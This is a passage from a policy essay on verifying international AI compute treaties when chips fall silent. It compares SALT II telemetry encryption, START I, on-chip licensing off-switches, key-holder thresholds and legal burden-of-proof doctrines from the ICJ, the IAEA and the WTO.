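| February 1985 | Violation | Violation, on "convincing evidence" from two years of tests |
| December 1985 | Violation | Violation, through deployment as well as testing |

The last column raises a problem for the middle one, because American confidence about the SS-25 grew while the Soviets were still encoding its tests. A Soviet lawyer could have argued that the encryption was evidently not impeding verification much. In December 1985 Reagan said that Soviet concealment impeded "our ability to know whether a type of missile is in compliance", as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported. Yet the same month's directive firmly stated that the SS-25 was not in compliance.

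The two claims are compatible, because encryption can impede verification without preventing it. It may have delayed the conclusion by a year or more. In 1984 the administration had judged the missile's ratio of re-entry vehicle weight to throw-weight from "the one test for which data are available". But an accuser that has to show impediment weakens its case about the missing data if it proves the underlying violation, and has less evidence that the missing data mattered if it doesn't.

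Miller notes that, according to the Arms Control Association, a private group that favoured SALT, American intelligence knew less about the SS-13 than about newer Soviet missiles. Moscow argued that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and so exaggerated the difference between it and the SS-25. Some of the doubt about the SS-25 may therefore have come from poor knowledge of the SS-13, which no change in encryption during the 1980s could have fixed.

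A Soviet commissioner denied hiding data on an SS-25 test, according to a secret 1984 American report that Gertz describes. He added that the two sides had "no strict obligations to act in accordance" with a treaty that the United States had not ratified. Miller reports that Moscow called its record consistent with SALT II and pressed for more specific charges. In December 1985 the White House complained that the Soviets still claimed to be in complete compliance.

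How much either side used the Commission is unclear. Miller wrote in July 1985 that the Soviets refused to discuss encryption there, while the White House claimed extensive exchanges. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Commission was especially active under Carter and that its role was heavily played down in Reagan's first term. He adds that public accusations of cheating made useful dialogue harder.

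Reagan ended American observance of SALT II on 27 May 1986, mainly because of a pattern of Soviet violations. His later *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* listed extensive encryption as one of four violations of the agreement and said that Moscow had corrected none of them. Encryption was only one of his reasons for leaving, but nearly eight years after the July test, the treaty had produced no remedy short of abandoning it.

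### The price of proving the point

The Soviets asked for more specific charges. According to Gertz, one Soviet official even asked the Americans to specify what information they could not pick up. Encryption was illegal only when it impeded verification, so a state accused of breaking the rule could reasonably ask what it had blocked.

Washington refused because the answer would have revealed the limits of its electronic collectors. Suppose the Americans said that, with fuel-flow readings encoded, they could measure the invented missile's throw-weight only to within 150 kilograms. The Soviets would then know that any successor below 1,200 kilograms could still pass for an old type, since 1,200 minus 150 is 1,050. They would also know which channels to keep encoding. If the Americans complained about fuel flow but not about another encoded reading, the Soviets might guess that the United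 States had another way to obtain it.

The US refusal to identify the channels also had a drawback, because the accusation then rested on Washington's word. An honest Soviet government would not have known which channels to stop encrypting, while a dishonest one could cite the refusal as proof that the charge was baseless. Outsiders could not tell whether the Soviet government was being honest.

Miller traces the problem to the original bargain, in which both superpowers wanted to keep the right to encrypt and tighter limits would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities. The treaty therefore left each side to decide for itself whether the other was hindering its verification. The American proposal of October 1978 suggests that tighter limits need not have revealed those capabilities fully, because an agreed list of protected data need not match what a state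 can intercept. Negotiators can add items that they already obtain by other means, though a careful opponent will still learn something from the items they fight for.

Turner's total ban would have avoided this problem, because an accuser would only have had to show that a signal was encrypted. It would not have had to reveal which channel it missed, how accurately it measured throw-weight or where its antennas were.

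Chip attestation would avoid part of the problem too. Both sides would know what a report contains and when it is due, so a verifier could announce that a report was missing without revealing any secrets. The problem returns if the verifier wants to claim that the chip kept computing after it stopped reporting. The accused state will ask how the verifier knows, and the answer may be an informant or a satellite whose abilities the verifier wants to hide. Readings from a power meter that both sides agreed to install would be easier to use openly. A treaty body could hear secret evidence in private, although governments might not trust its staff to protect their sources.

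### START I and New START

In 1991 the two sides signed START I, the next major treaty on long-range missiles, which took an approach much closer to Turner's. It required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests and, with limited exceptions, banned encryption and jamming. It also restricted capsules that would let a missile record its telemetry on board and drop the tape by parachute, leaving nothing to intercept. This loophole had worried American officials in 1979, when they told Robinson that the Soviets were developing such a "tape bucket".

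Each side also had to hand over tapes of the telemetry after a test. Because a recording is of little use to someone who does not know how the data are arranged, the treaty's protocol required a description of the format, including the number of bits in each word, the number of words in each frame and the position of each measurement. Data broadcast from the re-entry vehicle itself were exempt. The format description was due within 65 days of the flight, a deadline that the annotated text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) links to an agreement in the treaty's compliance commission.

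Under these rules, an outsider could check whether a signal was encrypted on a flight where the treaty did not allow it, and whether the description had arrived by day 65. The accuser no longer had to prove that the missing data had made a limit harder to check. A state that missed the deadline might have an excuse, but it could not deny that it owed the information.

A damaged tape would have been a closer parallel to a silent chip than an encoded signal was, because an honest state can send a damaged tape by mistake. The receiving state could reasonably count the delivery as incomplete and ask for another copy, which the sender can provide if it kept the original recording. This remedy resolves an accidental failure and makes repeated failures suspicious. It also suggests that a chip treaty should, where possible, require chips to store their reports securely until the verifier acknowledges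 them.

New START, signed in 2010, kept only a small part of this system. The two sides would exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and the treaty had no general ban on encryption. It did not limit throw-weight, so telemetry was much less necessary for checking its main provisions. The US finding in 2023 that Russia was not complying with the treaty concerned inspections and consultations, not telemetry. Negotiators can evidently relax a reporting duty when the limits it supports disappear. For chips, the response to a missing report could reasonably depend on what the report would have proved. A missing report matters less if the treaty only counts the chip than if it restricts the chip's workload.

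### How far the comparison goes

The largest difference between encrypted telemetry and a missing chip report is that when an encoded signal arrived, the Americans knew someone had chosen to encode it. The dispute was about why, and with what effect. A missing chip report doesn't show that anyone made a decision, so a chip treaty that copied the word "deliberate" from SALT II would be weaker than the original.

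The START I solution does not transfer easily to chips either. Missile tests are rare and carefully planned, so a state can be expected to deliver the data from every one. If each missing chip report counted as a breach, an honest state with the fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier would break the treaty every day. A chip treaty can still follow START I in making the missing report itself the trigger, provided the response is mild enough for an honest state to accept every day. The response might be a repair order when one chip stops reporting and an inspection when a thousand do.

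SALT II was never ratified, which is another reason for caution. The Soviet commissioner could say that his country had no strict obligations, which he could not have said under a treaty in force. Miller thinks ratification would have given the two sides a chance to agree on norms that reduced the ambiguity. The earlier complaint under SALT I, which apparently led the Soviets to stop encoding for a time, supports this view. A vague clause may work between governments that want it to. But the encoded test of December 1978 took place while both sides were still trying to finish the treaty, so the breakdown under Reagan cannot fully explain the dispute.

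Telemetry and compliance reports also reach the verifier differently. SALT II gave the Americans no right to receive telemetry. They intercepted signals that the Soviets had sent to their own engineers, and the treaty only limited how far the Soviets could obstruct the interception. An attestation treaty would require the state to send its reports to the verifier, as START I required the parties to give each other telemetry tapes. This would make it easier to establish that a report was missing, and the state could not argue, as the Soviets did, that the data were never meant for anyone else.

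Interception had one advantage over compliance reports, though, because Soviet engineers needed the telemetry to learn why a missile had worked or failed. The Soviet Union could not simply stop measuring, so to hide the data it had to encrypt it or develop a system for recovering tapes. A chip operator does not need compliance reports, and a chip that stops sending them can train a model just as well as before, so any disadvantage to withholding them has to come from the treaty. The most direct way to create one is to make the chip stop computing.

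## What happens if a silent chip shuts itself off?

A fail-closed chip loses its licence when its reports stop, and it soon stops computing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains how a manufacturer could build such a chip.

### How the off-switch works

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stores a *usage allowance*, the number of operations it will still permit.

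1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the operation doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature fits, the block adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
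5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the operation until another licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an operator from using one licence twice. In attestation the chip holds a secret key, but for licensing, Petrie's main design puts only a public key on the chip. That key can check licences but cannot make them, so taking a chip apart reveals nothing that would unlock it.

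Petrie does not specify how the issuer decides whom to license. Under a treaty, the verifier would presumably sign only after receiving a valid compliance report along with the nonces. A chip that sent nothing could not get a licence even if the verifier were willing to grant one, because the verifier would have no nonce to sign.

A chip that needs licences to run eventually stops if its operator unplugs the network cable. Petrie rejects the seemingly simpler approach of leaving chips running and sending an "off" signal to any that are used in violation, because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is offline, in an unknown place and inside a shielded room. Under that approach, an operator who planned to cheat would unplug the cable first, and the chip would keep running.

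Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken link. The length of this grace period depends on how heavily the chip is used, because the licence limits operations rather than hours. A licence sized for three days at full speed lasts 30 days at a tenth of the speed. An idle chip could also build up a large allowance before a blackout unless the treaty capped it.

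A power cut wipes out any remaining allowance, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. Suppose a storm cuts both the power and the network at a data centre whose chips have three days of allowance left. When the power returns an hour later, the chips stay off until somebody delivers new licences. The grace period therefore covers a network failure but not a power failure. Storing the allowance in permanent memory would solve this but add another component to protect from tampering.

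### Shutdown by order

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), requires someone to make a decision before the chips stop, instead of using expiry dates. The power-off clause in its Article VII takes effect only if the treaty's technical body judges that it lacks enough assurance. The article would also let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance.

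At first, the Council would consist of the United States and China. The Council needs consensus to act, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Either state could therefore block an order to switch off its own chips, so the clause as drafted would be hardest to use against the two states whose AI programmes matter most. The head of the technical body may make some urgent changes for 30 days without the Council's approval, such as lowering the limit on training runs, but power-off orders are not on that list.

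If chips need a licence signed by both governments to keep running, they stop when the governments cannot agree, whereas they would keep running if the governments had to agree on a shutdown order. The MIRI draft also requires both sides to agree before medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, can start. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve these runs in writing.

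The draft relies on inspectors because its authors do not think current chips are secure enough to enforce compliance on their own. They estimate that suitable on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and are optimistic that existing chips could then be retrofitted within one to two years. Petrie's blocks are part of the silicon, so nobody could add them to a finished chip. In a treaty's first years, shutdown would therefore mostly mean an order to turn chips off, with an inspector checking that it was followed.

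### The case for automatic shutdown

Under SALT II, the Soviet Union could keep testing missiles while the two sides argued about telemetry. Automatic shutdown would deny chip operators the same advantage, because an operator who unplugged the network cable could keep using the chips only until their remaining allowance ran out.

The verifier would also need much less information. In the earlier example, the probability that a silent chip was cheating was either 80 per cent or 9 per cent, depending on how often honest chips miss reports. Two governments could argue over that probability for years, but they do not need it to decide whether a licence has expired.

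A verifier can also decline to renew a chip's licence without alleging anything about what the chip was doing, whereas the United States made an accusation over Soviet encryption. If the fault was innocent, the operator repairs it, the chip restarts and neither government has to withdraw an accusation.

The rule costs an honest operator money only when a healthy chip cannot report, since a broken chip would be idle anyway. Suppose a site with 10,000 healthy chips loses its link for five days, its licences run out after three, and a chip rents for $3 an hour. The site would lose 480,000 chip-hours over the two days of shutdown, worth about $1.4 million. This may overstate the loss, because a site with no network cannot serve outside customers even if its chips are licensed. Failures would be most expensive when everything works except the reporting or licensing system.

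### Would the chips really stop?

Petrie's design requires an attacker to disable every block, because a single working block can spoil the chip's calculations, whereas an attacker usually needs to find only one gap in a computer's defences. If each attempt to disable a block has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding without damaging the chip, the chance of unlocking a chip with 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an NVIDIA H100.

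The weak point is the assumption that the blocks are independent, because blocks with the same design have the same flaws, and a thief with the issuer's secret key could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and mixing several kinds of block, including one that needs no cryptography. That kind stores 10,000 secret bits and reveals up to 50 of them with each licence. To make the secret last, Petrie would issue its licences monthly instead of daily, but even then about half the bits could be exposed after five years. Every restart would also use up a licence, which is awkward for a site with unreliable power.

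Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret private project that has about $1 billion to spend. A treaty has to deal with what he considers a harder case, a state that openly tries to unlock its chips and may have helped to design or manufacture them. Such a state could leave out the blocks or alter them at the factory. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1 per cent of chips were altered and the alteration was recognisable, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip, and would cost about $9 million at roughly $30,000 a chip. If only one chip in 1,000 were altered, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and a fleet of a million would contain 1,000 chips that nobody could switch off.

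Tampering that defeats the off-switch would be worse than having no off-switch if the verifier believed the silent chips had stopped. A power meter is more useful here than for ordinary chips whose cable has been cut, because fail-closed chips that nobody has tampered with should be almost idle once their allowances run out. If 10,000 silent fail-closed chips still draw several megawatts long after that, either someone has tampered with the off-switch or the meter is wrong.

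### When the safeguard itself fails

Web browsers have had to decide what to do when a security check gets no answer. The company that issues a website's certificate can revoke it, for instance if someone steals the site's key. Browsers used to check with the issuer's server that a certificate was still valid. If no answer came, the browser could open the page anyway (soft fail) or refuse to open it (hard fail). Most browsers opened the page, because otherwise one crashed server could have made thousands of working websites unreachable.

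Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, argued in 2012 that soft fail made the check nearly useless against an attacker, because anyone who could intercept a connection could usually block the answer too. The checks were also slow, with successful ones taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Google dropped most of these checks from its Chrome browser.

Some issuers have since turned to certificates that expire quickly. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025 and shut down its server for live revocation checks that August. Like one of Petrie's licences, a short-lived certificate expires even if no warning gets through.

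Expiry also causes trouble when somebody forgets to renew. The Firefox browser disables add-ons, the small programs that extend it, unless it can verify a signature from its developer, Mozilla. On 4 May 2019, a certificate that those signatures depended on expired, and Firefox began disabling working add-ons, including ad blockers and password managers. Mozilla could not quickly re-sign all of the roughly 15,000 add-ons, so it distributed a new certificate instead. The first fix went out within about half a day, through a channel meant for experiments, and did not reach users who had turned that channel off.

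A larger failure had occurred five months earlier, on 6 December 2018, when a certificate expired in software that Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms supplier, had sold to mobile networks in several countries. The phones and radio masts still worked, but in Britain about 32 million people who relied on O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day. In Japan, an outage at SoftBank affected about 30 million lines for more than four hours.

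A treaty in which every chip accepts licences from the same source would risk similar failures. One forgotten renewal could stop compliant chips in every member state, and the treaty body would be to blame. Staggering the expiry of licences would partly reduce this risk. Each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once a day at its own time, so users did not all lose them at the same moment. If licences likewise expired at different times, a verifier could investigate when the first few chips stopped unexpectedly, before the rest did. This would not help if a licensing fault lasted longer than the licences did.

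Essential services could also be exempt from shutdown. The MIRI draft exempts clusters no larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent from monitoring. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which its ban begins. But 1,600 chips could do the same work in about a week if they worked together equally well. A national hospital system might reasonably ask for 1,600 exempt chips, and a government that wanted to cheat could use them for a forbidden run during a week of silence.

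A slower mode might be a better compromise than a full exemption. Article VII would let the technical body limit how fast chips compute or exchange data, to permit everyday use of AI models while preventing large training runs. A treaty could apply such limits to a hospital's chips when they fell silent, so that the hospital could still use them to analyze scans. The hospital would have slower service during every outage, and the verifier would have to trust that the limits worked on chips it could no longer check.

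A government is unlikely to let its air defences depend on a rival's signature, so it would probably demand an exemption for military chips. But from outside, an exempt military data centre may look much like a forbidden training site. The MIRI draft would keep sensitive sites under verification, but with more automated methods and less access for foreign inspectors. Inspectors would then have less backup evidence if a site's automated reports stopped.

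### Who holds the keys?

Automatic shutdown gives the licence issuer power over another state's computing. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *m* signatures, any *m* holders acting together can keep a cheating state's chips running, and any *n* − *m* + 1 holders can stop an honest state's chips by refusing to sign.

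| Signatures needed | Holders needed to license a cheat | Holders needed to stop an honest state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

If only the United States and China hold signing keys, neither requiring one signature nor requiring both is attractive. If one signature is enough, each country can license its own chips, so the off-switch restrains neither. If both must sign, either country can shut down the other's chips by not signing. Fear of retaliation might deter each of them, but the country with less to lose if both countries' chips shut down would have the stronger position.

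The two numbers in each row of the table add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of holders, better protection against one danger means worse protection against the other. Improving both requires more holders. With five holders and three required signatures, the United States and China would need three other parties that both trusted and that could withstand pressure from either. Licences could still be issued with two servers broken, whereas if there were only two holders and both had to sign, one broken server would block a licence.

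Petrie warns that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of their licensing keys. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each additional copy is another that a thief could steal.

Even with well-protected keys, a holder may refuse to sign and claim that its server has crashed. The operator cannot tell from a missing licence whether the cause is a fault or a hostile decision, just as a verifier cannot tell from a missing report whether a chip has failed or its operator is violating the treaty. A treaty with automatic shutdown therefore needs a second default rule, for when the issuer is silent. The rule could require holders to explain every refusal by a fixed deadline, and let the remaining holders issue a short emergency licence if one of them misses the deadline.

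An outsider without any key could stop the chips by cutting a data centre's network for longer than the licences last. Petrie proposes backup channels such as satellite links, or couriers carrying storage devices. If his figure of about 10 kilobytes of nonces is for one chip, as it seems to be, a site with 10,000 chips would send about 100 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

The main drawback of a backup channel is the risk to secrecy. Petrie notes that owners of air-gapped data centres may worry that sending nonces out could lead to leaks. Nonces are random, and well-encrypted data also looks random, so a guard could not easily tell whether a courier's memory stick held nonces or stolen files. Couriers are also slow. If a round trip takes four days, licences have to last longer than that, which gives an operator who goes silent on purpose more time to compute before the chips stop.

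### The kill-switch dispute

American politicians, NVIDIA and the Chinese government have argued about kill switches, partly over the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. A version by Republican congressman Bill Huizenga states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.

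The Chip Security Act does not order the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from building one, and it does not affect the department's other enforcement powers. Its wording is therefore narrower than the description in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, according to which the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Critics have also worried about where the bill might lead. It would order a study of further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The study in Huizenga's version covers methods of preventing "unauthorized use" and does not name kill switches.

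The same text nearly sets a default rule for silent chips. It lets the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. So an unanswered location check could lead to a report to the American government while the chip kept running.

A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the White House had not endorsed it. In early December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs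 on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that package, though it has passed one every year for the last half century.

NVIDIA's position has changed on tracking, though apparently not on shutdown. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland notes. NVIDIA now plans to require its own Fleet Intelligence tool at foreign neoclouds. It has also signalled openness to government limits on chip exports to American adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called a notable shift. But a tool that reports a chip's location does not give anyone the power to shut it down, and the company says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it.

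China has raised the same fear about American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

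Unlike with a hidden kill switch, both states under a treaty would know about the off-switch, could inspect its design and might hold some of the keys. The off-switch would also have to apply to both states' chips, whereas Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States. These terms would probably not reassure Beijing or Washington, since the hardware would still be designed to let foreigners stop a state's chips. If they refused the off-switch, a treaty could still impose a consequence on the state and leave its chips running.

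## What happens if silence is presumed to be a violation?

Presuming a violation pressures the state instead of stopping its chips. It can take four forms, which differ in what the verifier presumes and whether the state can answer.

### Four versions of the presumption

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips sends no reports for three days.

The verifier may treat the silence as a **breach of the duty to report**, because the state promised reports and did not deliver them. To establish the breach, the verifier needs only the reporting schedule and a log of what its server received. It does not need to establish what the chips did, just as a pharmacy that loses its drug register breaks the rules even if no drugs are missing.

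The verifier may instead treat the silence as **evidence of a hidden breach**, such as a secret training run, and weigh it with everything else it knows. In the earlier example of a whole site going silent, the chance of a deliberate blackout was at most 17 per cent, too low to justify an accusation without more evidence.

Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the verifier concludes that there was a hidden breach unless the state proves otherwise. This shifts the burden of proof to the state, which loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under an **irrebuttable presumption**, the verifier accepts no explanation, even if an earthquake destroyed the building that housed the chips.

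| Version | What the verifier has to show | What the state can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty to report | A report was due and did not arrive | It did arrive, or sending it was impossible |
| Evidence of a hidden breach | Silence and other facts together point to a breach | The facts have an innocent explanation |
| Rebuttable presumption | A report was due and did not arrive | Proof that there was no hidden breach |
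| Irrebuttable presumption | A report was due and did not arrive | Nothing |

An irrebuttable presumption has little merit. It would require the verifier to declare a state in violation even when everyone knew it was innocent. If the aim is to frighten operators into better maintenance, a heavier penalty for the missing report would do that without a false accusation.

### The case for shifting the burden

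The argument for a rebuttable presumption runs as follows.

1. The state controls the chips and the building around them.
2. It is therefore better placed than the verifier to explain a silence.
3. It is also better placed to prevent one, for instance by laying a second cable or renewing certificates on time.
4. If the verifier will find it in breach unless it explains, it will explain more often and maintain its equipment better.

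If this is true, the verifier gets more information and fewer silences, and the silences that remain unexplained are more suspicious. How much more suspicious depends on how often an honest state can explain its outages. Suppose that over 50 years a state has 50 innocent outages and one deliberate blackout, and that it has a one in ten chance of passing off the blackout as an accident. The verifier finds a breach whenever it gets no convincing explanation.

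| Innocent outages the state can explain | Expected wrong findings in 50 years | Chance that a given finding is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 10 | 8 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2.5 | 26 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.5 | 64 per cent |

If unexplained silence is presumed to be a violation, more than nine in ten findings against a state that could explain four in five of its outages would be wrong, even though that state would seem cooperative by most standards. The presumption is reliable only if honest states can explain almost all of their outages.

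### Can the state explain?

In *Corfu Channel* (ICJ, 1949), the United Nations court for disputes between states considered what one can infer from a state's control of a place. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but argued that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

The Court refused to shift the burden of proof. A state does not necessarily know about every unlawful act on its territory, and control alone does not make it responsible. But control also keeps evidence out of the injured state's reach, so the Court allowed that state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A state that is asked about such an act cannot just reply that it knows nothing.

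The evidence against Albania was largely physical. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that laying the mines took at least two hours. The experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. Albania had watched the strait closely enough to fire on passing ships. When it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British navy but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

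Albania's failure to speak up thus counted as evidence, alongside the lookout posts and the boat test. A chip verifier could likewise treat a site's silence as evidence of a violation if the site kept drawing full power and its owner turned inspectors away, but the silence alone would not be enough. Judge Zoričić, who dissented, thought even the evidence against Albania was too weak, partly because a new government with no diplomatic experience might behave oddly for innocent reasons. An inexperienced chip operator might do so too.

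Britain swept the Corfu Channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to collect evidence. The International Court of Justice found that this violated Albanian sovereignty, and warned that a right to intervene to secure evidence would in practice belong only to the most powerful states. A verifier therefore needs a treaty right to enter a data centre whose chips have stopped reporting.

A state may know why its chips went silent but be unwilling to say. Britain was in a similar position when the ICJ asked it for a set of naval orders and it refused on grounds of secrecy. The court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal, but it had plenty of other evidence about how the ships had behaved, and there may be no such evidence about a silent military data centre.

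Explaining a missing report is likely to reveal more than the report itself would have. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a rival could combine even narrow compliance data with satellite images, power use and hiring records to work out a laboratory's development schedule. It could also store the data and analyse them later with better tools. The article suggests that monitoring should separate the compliance claim from everything else, and let the inspected state check what information has left the building. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

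Explaining the silence may not be enough. A repair bill can show that a cable broke, but not what the chips did while it was broken. If the treaty presumes a secret training run, the state has to prove that none took place, which it may only be able to do with a signed record stored on the chips or an agreed power meter. Drafters could make this easier by presuming only that the silence was deliberate, which the repair bill would be enough to rebut. But a state could then cut its own cable, train in secret, and present the repair bill as evidence of an accident.

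Iraq shows how badly a demand for proof can go. In 1991 it destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present and without keeping good enough records to prove it. Inspectors spent years trying to account for the missing stocks. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to make a full declaration, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. American investigators later concluded that the stocks no longer existed, so Iraq had been innocent of the main charge but unable to prove it. The case is an imperfect guide to how an honest state would fare, because Iraq had lied about these programmes for years and wanted Iran to stay uncertain about them.

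### Can the state prevent it?

A state can buy better equipment, but it cannot stop the verifier's server from crashing or outsiders from attacking the reporting system. If silence is presumed to be a violation unless the state shows otherwise, a hostile third country could provoke an accusation by cutting a cable. The accused state would then have to prove who was responsible, and governments often need months to trace a cyberattack.

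The law of state responsibility has an excuse for such cases, called *force majeure*. Article 23 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible for the state to perform an obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state accepted the risk. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them as a statement of customary law.

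An earthquake that destroyed a site's power supply and every link to the outside would probably qualify. An attack by another state might also qualify, since the Commission's commentary includes human causes as well as natural ones. A certificate that expired because somebody forgot to renew it would not qualify. A storm that cut a site's only cable is a harder case, because the state did not cause the storm but did choose to rely on one cable.

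The standard of impossibility is strict. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, New Zealand complained that France had removed two agents from a Pacific island where it had agreed to keep them for three years. France pleaded force majeure over one agent's medical evacuation. The tribunal rejected the plea because force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, not just greater difficulty in performing an obligation. A state whose cable had broken could have its plea rejected for the same reason if a courier could have carried the reports out on a memory stick.

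Force majeure also excuses a failure to report only while the obstacle lasts, so the state must resume reporting once the link works again. Even when the excuse is valid, as after a real earthquake, the verifier still does not know whether anyone used the surviving chips for a forbidden run.

A treaty could be more generous than the general law by listing common causes of failure, such as a fault at the verifier's end, and stating what proof each requires. That would help honest operators most with the small outages that force majeure rarely covers.

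### Will the state cooperate?

The last step in the argument assumes that somebody will judge the state's explanation fairly. A state gains from explaining only if

chance that the verifier accepts the explanation × cost of a finding of breach > cost of revealing the information

If a finding of violation would do the state 10 units of harm and explaining would expose secrets whose loss would do 3, the state should explain only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. An impartial body might accept most honest explanations. A rival that wants to accuse might accept only one in ten, in which case the state would do better to keep its secrets and accept the finding. The presumption is meant to make states explain, but here it gives the state a reason to stay silent, and the accuser treats that silence as further proof. War on the Rocks notes that opponents of an agreement at home can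 use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, which gives even a moderate government a reason to reject explanations.

The procedure that follows a silence therefore matters, and nuclear inspections offer one model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Paragraph 19 of its model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, covers cases in which the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The IAEA's Board of Governors may then report the state to the UN Security Council, but it must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

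Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, interprets the paragraph through its drafting history. The negotiators doubted that inspectors would ever find conclusive proof of diversion, and wanted the Board to be able to act without it. They also wanted to protect states from action over trivial matters. On his reading, a state that refuses to cooperate commits a serious breach whether or not it has diverted anything. But the Board cannot conclude that material went into weapons simply because nobody knows where it went, and needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not.

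The problem need not be the state's fault. The IAEA has described paragraph 19 as covering an inability to verify "owing to technical or other circumstances", which would seem to include broken equipment. Reporting such a case would be different from accusing the state of cheating. When the IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, the title of its *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* listed non-compliance and the inability to verify separately.

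The Board has used its powers sparingly. By Carlson's count, it had reported six states for non-compliance by 2022. When South Korea and Egypt failed to declare nuclear material or activities, the starting presumption was that each might be hiding diversion, and each had to show otherwise. The Board considered both cases very serious but did not find either state non-compliant. Carlson attributes the failures partly to poor training and weak regulators. Both states rebutted the presumption, but they did so before a board of many governments, which a treaty between two rivals would lack.

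Paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement applies when a state has a good reason to restrict access temporarily, such as a major safety problem. The state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. Carlson reports that no state had used the clause by 2022. The same approach would suit chips well, because a state with a broken network could offer power readings or a visit instead of arguing about blame.

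### Filling the gap with an estimate

Trade law lets investigators use other sources when a firm does not provide information. A country may impose anti-dumping duties on goods that foreign firms sell there for less than their normal value, usually the price in the firms' home market. Investigators need the firms' sales records to make this comparison. Under Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement, if a firm refuses access or does not supply the information within a reasonable time, investigators may decide on the "facts available". These can include figures from the competitors who asked for the investigation.

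An annex to the agreement limits this power. Investigators must warn the firm in advance and treat second-hand figures with special caution. They may not ignore imperfect data from a firm that has "acted to the best of its ability". A firm that withholds information may still get a worse result than if it had cooperated.

In a dispute over Japanese steel, American investigators asked Kawasaki Steel for sales data from a California company it half owned. That company was among the firms that had requested the investigation, and it did not give Kawasaki the data. The investigators assumed the worst about the missing figures. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, reasoning that a firm can cooperate fully and still fail to obtain what investigators want.

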